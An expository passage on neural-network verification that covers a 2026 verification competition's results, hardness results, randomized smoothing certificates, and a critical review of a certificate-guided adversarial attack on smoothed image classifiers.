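The organisers tightened the rules on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits. One tool could then prove that a property held while another reported a counterexample just outside the allowed region, and both answers could count as correct. Now the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's output in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the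 tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the regular-track instances (58.8%) and refuted 1,182 (35.0%). It left 209 (6.2%) without a correct answer, one of them because the organisers judged its answer incorrect. The table shows some of the benchmarks behind these totals.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | No correct answer |
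|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classification | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, image classification | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Hard cases from certifiable training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
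| All 24 regular benchmarks | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Reluplex once needed hours for a single query on the kind of network used in the aircraft benchmark. Three tools now settle all 186 of the benchmark's instances. The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million in VGG16. As with the mixed-integer verifier, a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance but left 23 unsettled on a Tiny-ImageNet network with 3.6 million parameters.

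The 60 hard cases come from six networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The benchmark's designers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, then deliberately included images on which it had failed to finish within 1,000 seconds. The 22 open cases show that certifiable training does not make every input easy to verify, but they don't represent a typical failure rate because of how the images were selected.

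An entry called SuperSimple helps show how much branching contributes. It runs PGD, then tries a proof with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if neither works. On the 16 benchmarks where it solved at least one instance, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,087, but completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,607. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so some of its failed proofs may be timeouts. Even so, the contrast suggests that PGD finds most of the known counterexamples in this competition, while most proofs need more than a single relaxation of the whole region. Some of the unsettled instances may also have adversarial examples that no tool has found.

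More than half of the 80 counterexamples that separate SuperSimple from α,β-CROWN are hidden ones from SoundnessBench. SuperSimple found none there, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and another tool, Vibecheck, found 39. The published results don't identify which part of each tool found them, so they are only indirect evidence that branch and bound works as an attack. But they show that a combined verifier can find attacks that a basic PGD run misses.

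The figures for proofs need more caution than those for counterexamples, because a false proof is counted unless another tool refutes it. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. It still got credit for nine proofs on a benchmark of image generators, one more than any other tool. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT got credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN got credit for 123. ACT may have better bounds for these networks, but the competition did not check its proofs independently. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

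Trust is a more pressing question for Vibecheck, which came second, because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0 and received no penalties. This is good evidence that the tool works, but it doesn't prove that the code is sound.

### Hardness and the limit of unlimited computation

Verification is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, because ReLUs can imitate logic. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Then

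1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if a is true, b is true or c is false, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up many such clauses, with further units to rule out fractional inputs. Asking whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is then the same as asking whether any assignment satisfies them all, a standard NP-complete problem. An efficient method for every network would therefore solve every such logic problem efficiently too.

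Approximating r* is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of r*, where n is the number of units. As an illustration, ln n is about 9 for n = 10,000, which would correspond to certifying a ninth of the true radius. The theorem concerns how the factor grows for large n, so it doesn't set an exact limit at this size. Their proof builds on the known difficulty of approximating set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item. Under a stronger assumption about logic problems, they also rule out some algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time.

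The theorem also limits attacks. Suppose an efficient attack always found an adversarial example within k times the minimum distance. Dividing the distance it found by k would give a radius between r*/k and r*, which is a certificate with the same guarantee. So if no efficient certificate can guarantee a factor of k, neither can any efficient attack. An attack without a guarantee may still find examples very close to the minimum distance, as the small errors in the earlier comparisons with exact distances show.

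Marro and Lombardi identified a harder problem for a defender who also has to train the network. An attacker can check a perturbation by running the network once, but the defender has to solve a verification problem to check even one proposed set of weights.

With unlimited computation, the bounds from attacks and certificates meet at r*. A ReLU network with n unstable units has at most 2^n combinations of on and off, and for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances a linear program can check each one. This covers only one fixed network, one input and one distance, and 2^n can be far more combinations than any real computer could check. When time is limited, an attack can still succeed after examining one combination, but a proof has to account for all of them.

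These hardness results concern the worst case, so a defender can partly avoid them by choosing a network that is easy to verify. Salman and colleagues note that training with interval arithmetic had produced some of the best certified accuracies of the time, even though interval arithmetic usually gives loose bounds. The training adapts the network to the bounds, which makes them tight enough for certification.

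Someone verifying an existing network doesn't have this choice. Salman and colleagues also tested an MNIST network with ordinary training and only 200 hidden units. At ε = 0.05, with an hour per image, the mixed-integer solver could only bound the adversarial error between 53% and 94%.

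## Randomized smoothing and two meanings of a tight bound

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network by certifying a different classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and predicts the label that any chosen base classifier f returns most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived a certified radius for this majority vote and proved it tight. "Tight" can mean two things here, and the theorem proves the one that does not give r*.

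### The smoothed classifier

Write ε for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every coordinate. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

The most likely label, A, has probability pA, and the runner-up, B, has probability pB. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and 10% "dog", then g(x) is "cat", pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1.

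The certificate applies to g, not to f, so an adversarial example for f at distance 0.1 does not contradict a certificate of 0.64 for g. In this section, r* is the distance to the nearest input where g changes its label.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, so a perturbation of length 0.64 barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. But f must label such noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same kind of noise added.

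### Deriving the radius

If an attacker moves x to x + δ, the bell-shaped distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ. The old and new distributions overlap, so the labels f gives around x limit the labels it can give around x + δ. To find the radius, we work out the smallest share A could have at x + δ, given that its share at x is pA.

For any noisy image z, divide its probability density around x + δ by its density around x. The ratio is

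exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² )

This ratio increases as z moves in the direction of δ and does not change as z moves perpendicular to δ. The worst possible f gives label A to a set of images that has probability pA around x but as little probability as possible around x + δ. We can build this set by adding the images with the lowest ratio first, until their total probability around x reaches pA. The result is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to test which of two distributions produced a sample, proves that no other set with probability pA around x has less probability around x + δ.

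Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary of the half-space lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x in the direction of δ. It is closer to x + δ by ‖δ‖, so the share of A there is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Starting with the highest ratios instead shows that the share of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The label cannot change while the first number is larger than the second, which is the case whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

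R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The share of A is at least 75% at distance 0.3, 61% at distance 0.5 and 50% at distance 0.64.

Brau and colleagues obtain the same radius from a bound on the slope, as in the earlier Lipschitz certificates. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's share gives a score that is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any f, so the difference between two such scores can fall by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. In the example, the difference is 2.56 and the maximum slope is 4, so the radius is again 0.64. The bound on the slope depends only on the noise, so the certificate does not require a Lipschitz constant for f.

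Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a certified defence and used inequalities from differential privacy. Their formula gives a radius of only about 0.20 in the example. Bai Li and colleagues improved on this result by using a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first provably optimal radius.

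### What the tightness theorem says

The theorem states that if pA + pB is at most 1, then for every perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier f that has these two probabilities at x and for which g(x + δ) is not A. The half-spaces from the derivation provide such an f. Someone who knows only σ, pA and pB therefore cannot certify any region that extends beyond the ball of radius R.

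In the theorem, f is chosen after δ and can depend on it. A defender already has a particular f and needs to know whether any δ just longer than R changes the label. If one does, R is tight in the stronger sense that it equals r*. The theorem's tightness does not imply this stronger kind, and Cohen and colleagues note the difference themselves.

Three base classifiers on a number line show how far apart the two can be. In each case, the input is x = 0, σ = 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies A and 10% B, so the certified radius is 0.64.

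| Inputs that f labels A | Certified radius R | Exact r* of g |
|---|---|---|
| Everything below 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Everything between −0.82 and 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Everything except a strip from −0.063 to 0.063 | 0.64 | infinite |

In the last row, the most noise falls in the strip labelled B when the input is in the middle of the strip, and even then B gets only 10% of the votes. So g returns A everywhere, and no adversarial example exists at any distance. Cohen and colleagues use the same construction to show that R can be as close to zero as we like while r* is infinite.

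The two meanings agree for the linear classifier in the first row. More than half of the noise always falls on the input's side of the boundary, so g and f give the same labels. If the boundary is at distance r*, the share of noise on the input's side is pA = Φ(r*/σ), and the formula gives σΦ⁻¹(pA) = r*. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, it gives the exact radius of 2 for any σ.

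Smoothing therefore treats every base classifier as if its boundary were flat and perpendicular to the attack. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the bound is the same for every model architecture and input. This lets smoothing work with networks of any size, but it also prevents the formula from distinguishing between the three rows.

### How sampling changes the certificate

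Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label as a guess for A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many get label A.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

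If exactly 90% of the copies in step 2 get label A, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With only 100 copies in that step, the radius would be about 0.38.

Step 4 assumes that all the remaining votes could go to a single rival class. This reduces the radius only slightly when there is one strong runner-up, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical, but it can reduce it a lot when the votes are spread out. With exact probabilities pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while setting pB to 1 − pA = 0.4 gives 0.13.

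Bounding pB separately avoids this loss but widens every confidence interval, because the usual correction for making many estimates at once divides α among all the labels. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) instead use a first batch of samples to sort the labels into a few groups, then bound the share of each group, so they typically need to divide α by only three to five. On ImageNet, this combines the strengths of both older methods, one of which certifies more images at small radii and the other at large radii.

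Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, as long as the noise has the distribution the proof assumes. A weak random number generator may not produce that distribution.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get label A, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n), so no certificate can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the caps are:

| Noisy copies, all labelled A | Largest certified radius |
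|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A classifier that returns A for every input has an infinite r*, but with 100,000 copies its certificate would still stop at 1.91. The certificate for the linear classifier whose exact radius is 2 would stop at the same value. More noise raises this cap but also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified at each ℓ2 radius. The column for radius 0 is ordinary accuracy.

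| σ | Cap on the radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the cap, so they are not evidence that adversarial examples exist at those distances.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to determine a winner. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions without contradicting any certificate. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave A with just over half the votes, so g still returns A, but a program that estimates g's output by sampling usually abstains.

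### Why the gap to the best attack stays unexplained

For small ReLU networks, exact solvers could show how much of the gap between certificate and attack came from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack, but no exact solver is available for a smoothed ImageNet classifier. Evaluating g exactly at a single input requires adding up the probability of every region of noise that f labels A, and there is no formula for this sum when f is a neural network. An exact attack would need these probabilities at every candidate input.

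Fixing the noise in advance does not solve the problem. With 1,000 fixed noise vectors, a mixed-integer program could represent the majority vote, but it would contain 1,000 copies of f, and one copy of a much smaller network is already hard for the solvers. The result would also apply to the vote over those 1,000 vectors instead of g itself.

Even to check an attack, we have to sample the votes at the new input and accept a small chance of error. Both the lower and the upper bound on r* therefore hold only with high probability.

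Cohen and colleagues tested their radius with a form of PGD on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They took images that the classifier labelled correctly and certified at some radius R, this time with α = 0.01, and searched for adversarial examples within multiples of R. Each attack took 20 steps and averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R.

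For the 53%, r* is at most 2R, so the certificate covers at least half the true distance. The other 47% may have no adversarial examples within 2R, or the attack may have missed them. The attack was fairly weak because it increased the average training loss of f on noisy copies, which is related to the vote shares but differs from them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave effective attacks on smoothed classifiers to others. Cullen and colleagues later measured attack distances for such classifiers with a method that uses the certificates.

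The gap between R and the distance an attack finds could therefore have several causes. The confidence bound lowers R slightly, merging the rival labels can lower it further, and the formula assumes the worst possible f. The attack may also miss closer adversarial examples. More samples reduce the loss from the confidence bound, but without an exact r* we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack.

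### Adding information about the base classifier

The tightness theorem rules out a larger radius only for someone who knows nothing else about f. The search over neighbouring certificates described earlier, for example, can certify a radius larger than R because it also uses vote shares at other inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) changes the noise without adding information about f. It lets the noise level differ between regions of the input space, as long as the level stays constant within the ball being certified.

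Delattre and colleagues use a limit on the slope of f. The worst-case classifier in the derivation jumps from A to B at its boundary. If f returns probabilities instead of a single label, and these change by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot jump, and the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L. They prove that the smoothed probability then cannot fall as fast as the standard bound allows.

We can calculate the gain for L = 4 and σ = 0.12, values that Delattre and colleagues use as an illustration. If the average probability of A over the noise is 0.9, the standard radius is 0.154. Following their slope bound until the probability reaches 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.180, which is 17% larger. At σ = 0.5, the same L would add only about 1%, because a ramp of width 0.25 is narrow compared with the noise, so slope information helps least at the noise levels needed for large radii.

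On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.12, Delattre and colleagues' adjusted radii brought the estimated robust accuracy closer to the accuracy under a PGD attack. But these radii are not certificates, because the researchers estimate L by gradient ascent, which may miss the steepest slope and so make the radius too large. They present the result as a partial explanation of the gap. The accuracy under attack is also uncertain. They say it would probably be lower if the attack targeted the smoothed classifier directly or was stronger than PGD.

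A sound version needs a proven upper limit on L. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the estimated local slope was 19, but multiplying the limits for all the layers gave about 10 billion. With L that large, the ramp is practically a jump and the gain disappears. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the estimated slope was 4.8 and the product of the limits was 6. A radius based on 6 would keep part of the gain, and it would be sound if the limits for the individual layers are correct.

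## Attacks that use certificates to choose their steps

Cohen and colleagues left it to others to develop effective attacks on smoothed classifiers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues propose the Certification Aware Attack, which uses the certificates of the classifier it attacks to set its step lengths. They conclude from its results that publishing certificates is a security risk.

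A smoothed classifier has a certificate at every input, including the altered images an attacker tries along the way, so the attacker can compute a new one after each step. Before the label changes, the certificate gives a distance that the next step must exceed to have any chance of changing it. Once the label has changed, the certificate for the wrong label gives a distance the attacker can move back towards the original image without losing that label. The attack therefore produces a smaller perturbation, which people and software are less likely to notice, without invalidating any certificate.

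### What counts as success against a majority vote

Cullen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a new label wins by more than the sampling error, meaning that the lower confidence limit on its vote share exceeds the upper limit on every other label's share. An attack that only makes the program abstain does not count.

The attack also needs a gradient, and a majority vote doesn't provide a useful one because each noisy copy votes for a single label, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change that vote. Cullen and colleagues therefore replace the vote with the Gumbel-softmax, a standard approximation that divides each vote among the labels in fractions that vary smoothly. The attacker needs access to the network's last layer, which a white-box attacker has, and must know the noise level σ. With the Gumbel-softmax, PGD and other standard attacks can also run against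 the smoothed classifier.

### Stepping over the boundary and back

In the first phase, the attack follows the gradient to shrink the gap between pA and pB, the vote shares of the original label and the runner-up. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius at the current point, since a shorter step cannot change the label.

One of the number-line classifiers from the previous section shows how this works. Its base classifier returns A between −0.82 and 0.82 and B elsewhere, and σ is 0.5. Suppose the original input is 0.1 and each step is 5% longer than the certified radius:

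1. At 0.1, the certified radius is 0.62. The attack moves 0.65 to the right and arrives at 0.75, where the label is still A.
2. At 0.75, the certified radius is 0.069. The attack moves 0.072 further and arrives at 0.822, where the label is B.

This adversarial example is 0.722 from the original, and r* is 0.719. The first certificate was loose, but the second, computed close to the boundary, was almost exact.

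The full method also uses the certificates from earlier steps. If the path ahead passes through several certified balls, the attack finds the point where the path leaves them all and goes slightly beyond it. The length of each step stays between a preset minimum and maximum, regardless of the certificates. If the label changes but the vote is too close for the change to count as a success, the attack increases the new label's lead until the result is clear.

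The second phase moves the adversarial example straight back toward the original, as in the earlier example of a certificate for a wrong label. If the first phase had overshot to 1.0 on the number line, where label B has a certified radius of 0.18, a step back of 95% of that radius would cut the distance to the original from 0.9 to 0.729.

Because each step stays within a certified region, the example keeps the same wrong label throughout this phase. The attack can therefore miss a closer example with a different wrong label. Cullen and colleagues expected this to hurt the attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, but they argue that its efficient search more than compensated.

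### Distances and running times

The main experiments were attacks on smoothed classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at two noise levels. The table compares the new attack with PGD, its closest competitor, and each cell lists the new attack's result first. "Excess" is how far the attack distance typically exceeds the certified radius, as a percentage of that radius.

| Dataset and σ | Success rate | Median ℓ2 distance | Excess | Seconds per image |
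|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

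Averaged over the two noise levels, the new attack's median distance was 11% lower than PGD's on MNIST, 12% lower on CIFAR-10 and about 50% lower on ImageNet. An earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Certified Defences to Attack Randomised Smoothing* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023), reports slightly higher ImageNet success rates for the new attack (65% and 55%), but these are still well below PGD's.

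The new attack took about a tenth of PGD's time on ImageNet. The speed helps researchers who test thousands of images, but it matters less for security, because an attacker with one target image can usually spend a minute on it.

Cullen and colleagues treat distance as a proxy for how easily someone would detect an attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 distance of 0.83 corresponds to a typical change of 3.8 levels per value on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and PGD's 0.92 corresponds to 4.2 levels. A person is unlikely to notice this difference, but an automatic detector might.

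The results also narrow the range in which r* can lie. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a typical successful run of the new attack shows that r* is at most 1.56 times the certified radius, compared with 1.72 times for PGD. The new attack therefore shortened PGD's typical distance by about 9%. No attack could shorten it by more than 42%, because none can succeed inside the certified radius.

Both attacks probably have more room for improvement on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, the new attack found examples within about 2.3 times the certified radius on roughly a third of the images. Cohen and colleagues' simple version of PGD succeeded within twice the radius on 53%, but they used a different network and noise level, so the comparison is rough.

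As the noise increased, the excess stayed the same on CIFAR-10 and grew on MNIST and ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues had expected more noise to make attacks easier, because averaging over a wider area smooths the gradients. They suggest that the certificates also became looser, but nobody can separate this effect from that of smoother gradients without exact distances.

### Images on which an attack failed

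The medians in the table include only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the hardest images can look better than one that succeeds on them at a large distance. This hardly affects the CIFAR-10 result at σ = 0.5, where the success rates were 91% and 92%, but it could account for much of the difference on ImageNet.

At σ = 1.0, the new attack succeeded on only 52% of the images. If we count every failure as further away than any success, the attack's median distance over all images would be at the 96th percentile of its successes, close to the largest distance it found. PGD's median would be at the 55th percentile of its own successes. We can't tell from the published figures which median would be smaller.

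The rule for choosing each attack's settings adds to the problem. Cullen and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest excess among those with a success rate above 90%, or the one with the highest success rate if none reached 90%. On ImageNet, PGD at σ = 0.5 and the new attack at both noise levels never reached 90%, so the rule selected the most successful setting for each, even if another setting found closer examples.

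Cullen and colleagues address part of this by also comparing the attacks at equal success rates. The new attack had a smaller average excess at every success rate it reached, by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and by more than 30 on MNIST and ImageNet. However, two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. They also tried up to 60 settings for their own attack, but 10 for PGD and 7 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which would tend to make their attack's best result look better even if the method were not.

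Image-by-image comparisons avoid some of these problems. At σ = 0.5, the new attack found the closest adversarial example on 73% of MNIST images and 87% of CIFAR-10 images, while PGD did so on 19% and 4%. Because the attacks had similar overall success rates, the new attack clearly did better than the tested versions of its competitors.

The corresponding ImageNet figure is harder to interpret. At σ = 0.5, the new attack reportedly found the closest example on 84% of attacked images, but it succeeded on only 63% of the images, while PGD succeeded on 82%. If both attacks were run on the same images, the new attack could have found the closest example on at most 77% (63/82) of the images where at least one attack succeeded. The 84% must then refer to a smaller group, perhaps the images on which the new attack itself succeeded.

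A test with different training shows the same selection effect working in PGD's favour. MACER is a training method that tries to enlarge the certified radii directly. The 2023 version of the work reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, again with the new attack first and PGD second:

| σ | Success rate | Median ℓ2 distance | Closest of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% / 55% | 1.09 / 0.90 | 72% / 26% |
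| 0.5 | 94% / 17% | 1.68 / 1.06 | 85% / 8% |
| 1.0 | 75% / 4% | 2.32 / 1.31 | 72% / 2% |

PGD has the smaller median in every row, largely because it succeeded on so few images, presumably the easiest. At each noise level, it found the closest example on about half of the images where it succeeded. The new attack's main advantage here was that it succeeded on many more images. PGD may have been at a disadvantage because, in this version of the work, it always took steps of length 20/255, or about 0.08. If the number of steps was limited, it could not have reached distant boundaries.

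The MACER network's certificates were also unusually small. At σ = 1.0, its median certified radius was 0.23, compared with 1.32 for the network in the main experiments. The two networks also differed in architecture, so MACER training may not be the cause. Both attacks exceeded the MACER network's radii by more than 1,000%, but because the radii were so small, this is weak evidence of how good the attacks were.

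### Whether the certificates caused the improvement

Unlike PGD, the new attack uses certificates, varies its step length, and returns towards the original input after crossing the decision boundary. An attacker can do the last two without a certificate.

All steps of the return phase lie on the straight line between the first adversarial example and the original image, so an attacker can easily replace the phase with a binary search on that line, checking only the label at each midpoint.

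Apart from sampling errors and the search's small tolerance, binary search ends at least as close to the original as the certificate method. The certificate method's steps stay inside balls certified for wrong labels, so they cannot pass the first point on the line where the original label returns. Binary search either stops at that point or passes it and finds another adversarial example closer to the original. PGD, as Cullen and colleagues describe it, has no return phase, so adding a binary search to it would have made the comparison fairer.

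In the first phase, the certified radius is large when one label dominates the vote and shrinks to zero as the vote approaches a tie, so the attack takes long steps at first and short ones near the boundary. A step length proportional to pA − pB would follow the same pattern without a proof. Not every way of varying the steps works well. DeepFool sets its step lengths from a linear approximation, and its median distance on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 was 2.44, nearly three times the new attack's.

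Cullen and colleagues' test with a wrong noise level, σ, comes closest to separating the effect of the step lengths from that of the guarantee. The attacker in this test knows the vote shares but has to guess σ. The radius is proportional to σ, so a guess that is 50% too high makes every radius 50% too large and no longer reliable as a certificate. Overestimating σ by 50% still gave smaller perturbations under some conditions. Cullen and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack works with limited knowledge. It also suggests that the attack benefits from a convenient step length, whether or not the region within that distance is safe.

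Part of the result also depends on ordinary tuning of the preset minimum step. The certified radius approaches zero near the decision boundary, so the minimum sets the step size there. Cullen and colleagues found that a larger minimum led to larger perturbations and more successful attacks, and they chose its value to favour small perturbations.

The other baselines don't settle the question either. AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, searches for any adversarial example within a preset distance, not the nearest one, which mostly explains its median of 4.00 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Finding minimum distances with it would require running it at many preset distances, which Cullen and colleagues thought would take too much computation.

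The Carlini-Wagner attack tries to minimise distance, and in the Reluplex experiments it came within about 12% of the optimum on average. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, its median distance was 3.13 on CIFAR-10 and 33 on ImageNet at the same noise level, about four and thirty times the new attack's. Differences this large suggest that the attack needed better tuning for smoothed classifiers. The formula Cullen and colleagues give for it also omits the constant c, which balances keeping the distance small against changing the label.

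The comparison left out some attacks designed to find minimum distances. DDN (decoupled direction and norm), from 2019, keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original. It shrinks the sphere by a small percentage whenever the image is adversarial and enlarges it whenever the image is not. The fast minimum-norm attack, from 2021, also adjusts its distance limit as it goes. Neither attack needs a certificate. The comparison also left out an earlier attack on smoothed classifiers, which Salman and others used for adversarial training. Cullen and colleagues call that work the closest to their own, but note that it used only a few noisy copies per step.

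An experiment could isolate the effect of certificates by running two versions of the same program on the same images. One version would use the certified radii. The other would be tuned as thoroughly, but would use step lengths that depend only on the iteration number or the score gap, and a binary search for the return phase. The published comparison shows only that the complete attack beats the chosen baselines.

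Cullen and colleagues also tried their attack on an MNIST network with certificates from interval arithmetic. It succeeded more often than PGD at a given distance, and they conclude that attackers gain an "information advantage" whatever the certification method. The test shows that the procedure can work with another kind of certificate, but it covered only one network and one competing attack, and they had not fully explored the settings of either. As in the main experiment, the comparison is also weakened because the new attack differed from PGD in more than its access to certificates.

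### The missing uncertified model

Every classifier in these experiments is certified, so the results cannot show whether certification makes a system easier to attack. Testing this would require attacking an uncertified model that performs the same task with similar accuracy.

The experiments don't show whether smoothing makes a network harder or easier to attack. Suppose a smoothed network's nearest adversarial examples are typically at a distance of 0.8, and an attack guided by certificates reduces the distance at which an attacker succeeds from 0.92 to 0.83. If the ordinary network's nearest examples are typically at 0.3, the smoothed network is still much harder to attack, even though the certificates help the attacker. If they are at 1.0, smoothing has made the network easier to attack, even without the new attack.

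Publishing a certificate does not change the classifier, so r* stays the same. Better information can only bring the attacker's result closer to r*. The attacker still cannot succeed within the certified radius, so Cullen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the security provided by certification is "illusory" if an attacker knows or can reconstruct the certificate. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that someone who assumed attackers would stay far outside that radius should assume a smaller safety margin.

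### Withholding radii and vote shares

Cullen and colleagues recommend that a deployed system return only the predicted label. Hiding the radius alone would not help much, because anyone with the vote shares and σ can calculate it. When the program assigns all remaining votes to a single rival, anyone who knows σ can also calculate a confidence score from a published radius. For example, a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5 means that the lower bound on pA is 90%.

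The recommendation to withhold the radii makes no difference against a white-box attacker, who has the weights and can compute every radius by running the network on noisy copies of the input. All the main experiments assume this kind of attacker, so they show what an attacker can do with certificates but do not measure how much a provider reveals by publishing them.

An attacker who can only query the model might learn something from certified radii, depending on which ones the provider publishes. The original image's radius gives the length of one step but not its direction. The attack needs a new radius at each point along its path, so the provider would have to return one for every image the attacker submits. The attacker would still have to estimate the gradient from many queries. Changing one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries per gradient on a 224 × 224 colour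 image, and sampling noise would hide most of the changes. Attacks that query in random directions need fewer queries, but they would also work with an ordinary confidence score, so the risk comes from returning a precise score, and certifying it adds little.

Returning only labels would make such attacks harder but would not stop them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a surrogate model that imitates the original, then attack the surrogate with full access. They expect this to take considerably more effort but leave the test to future work. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* and report a "major mismatch" between the settings that give large certificates and those that defeat such attacks while preserving accuracy. A provider who picks σ to produce large certified radii may therefore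 choose a poor value for defending against the attackers it is most likely to face.

Attackers can also produce their own guarantees, even when the defender has no certificate. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses the mathematics of smoothing to attack the target model. The attacker adds noise to an altered image, submits the noisy copies and counts the labels the model returns. A statistical test then guarantees that images from this noisy distribution will consistently get a wrong label.

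Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a defence that fails once the attacker learns a radius is weak. Hiding a hosted model's scores helps to keep its weights secret, but secret weights offer less protection than a secret key, because attacks designed on an approximate copy of a network often work on the original, while an approximate key is useless. Hiding scores can delay an attacker and increase the number of queries needed, which may give the provider time to notice, but it cannot replace robustness.

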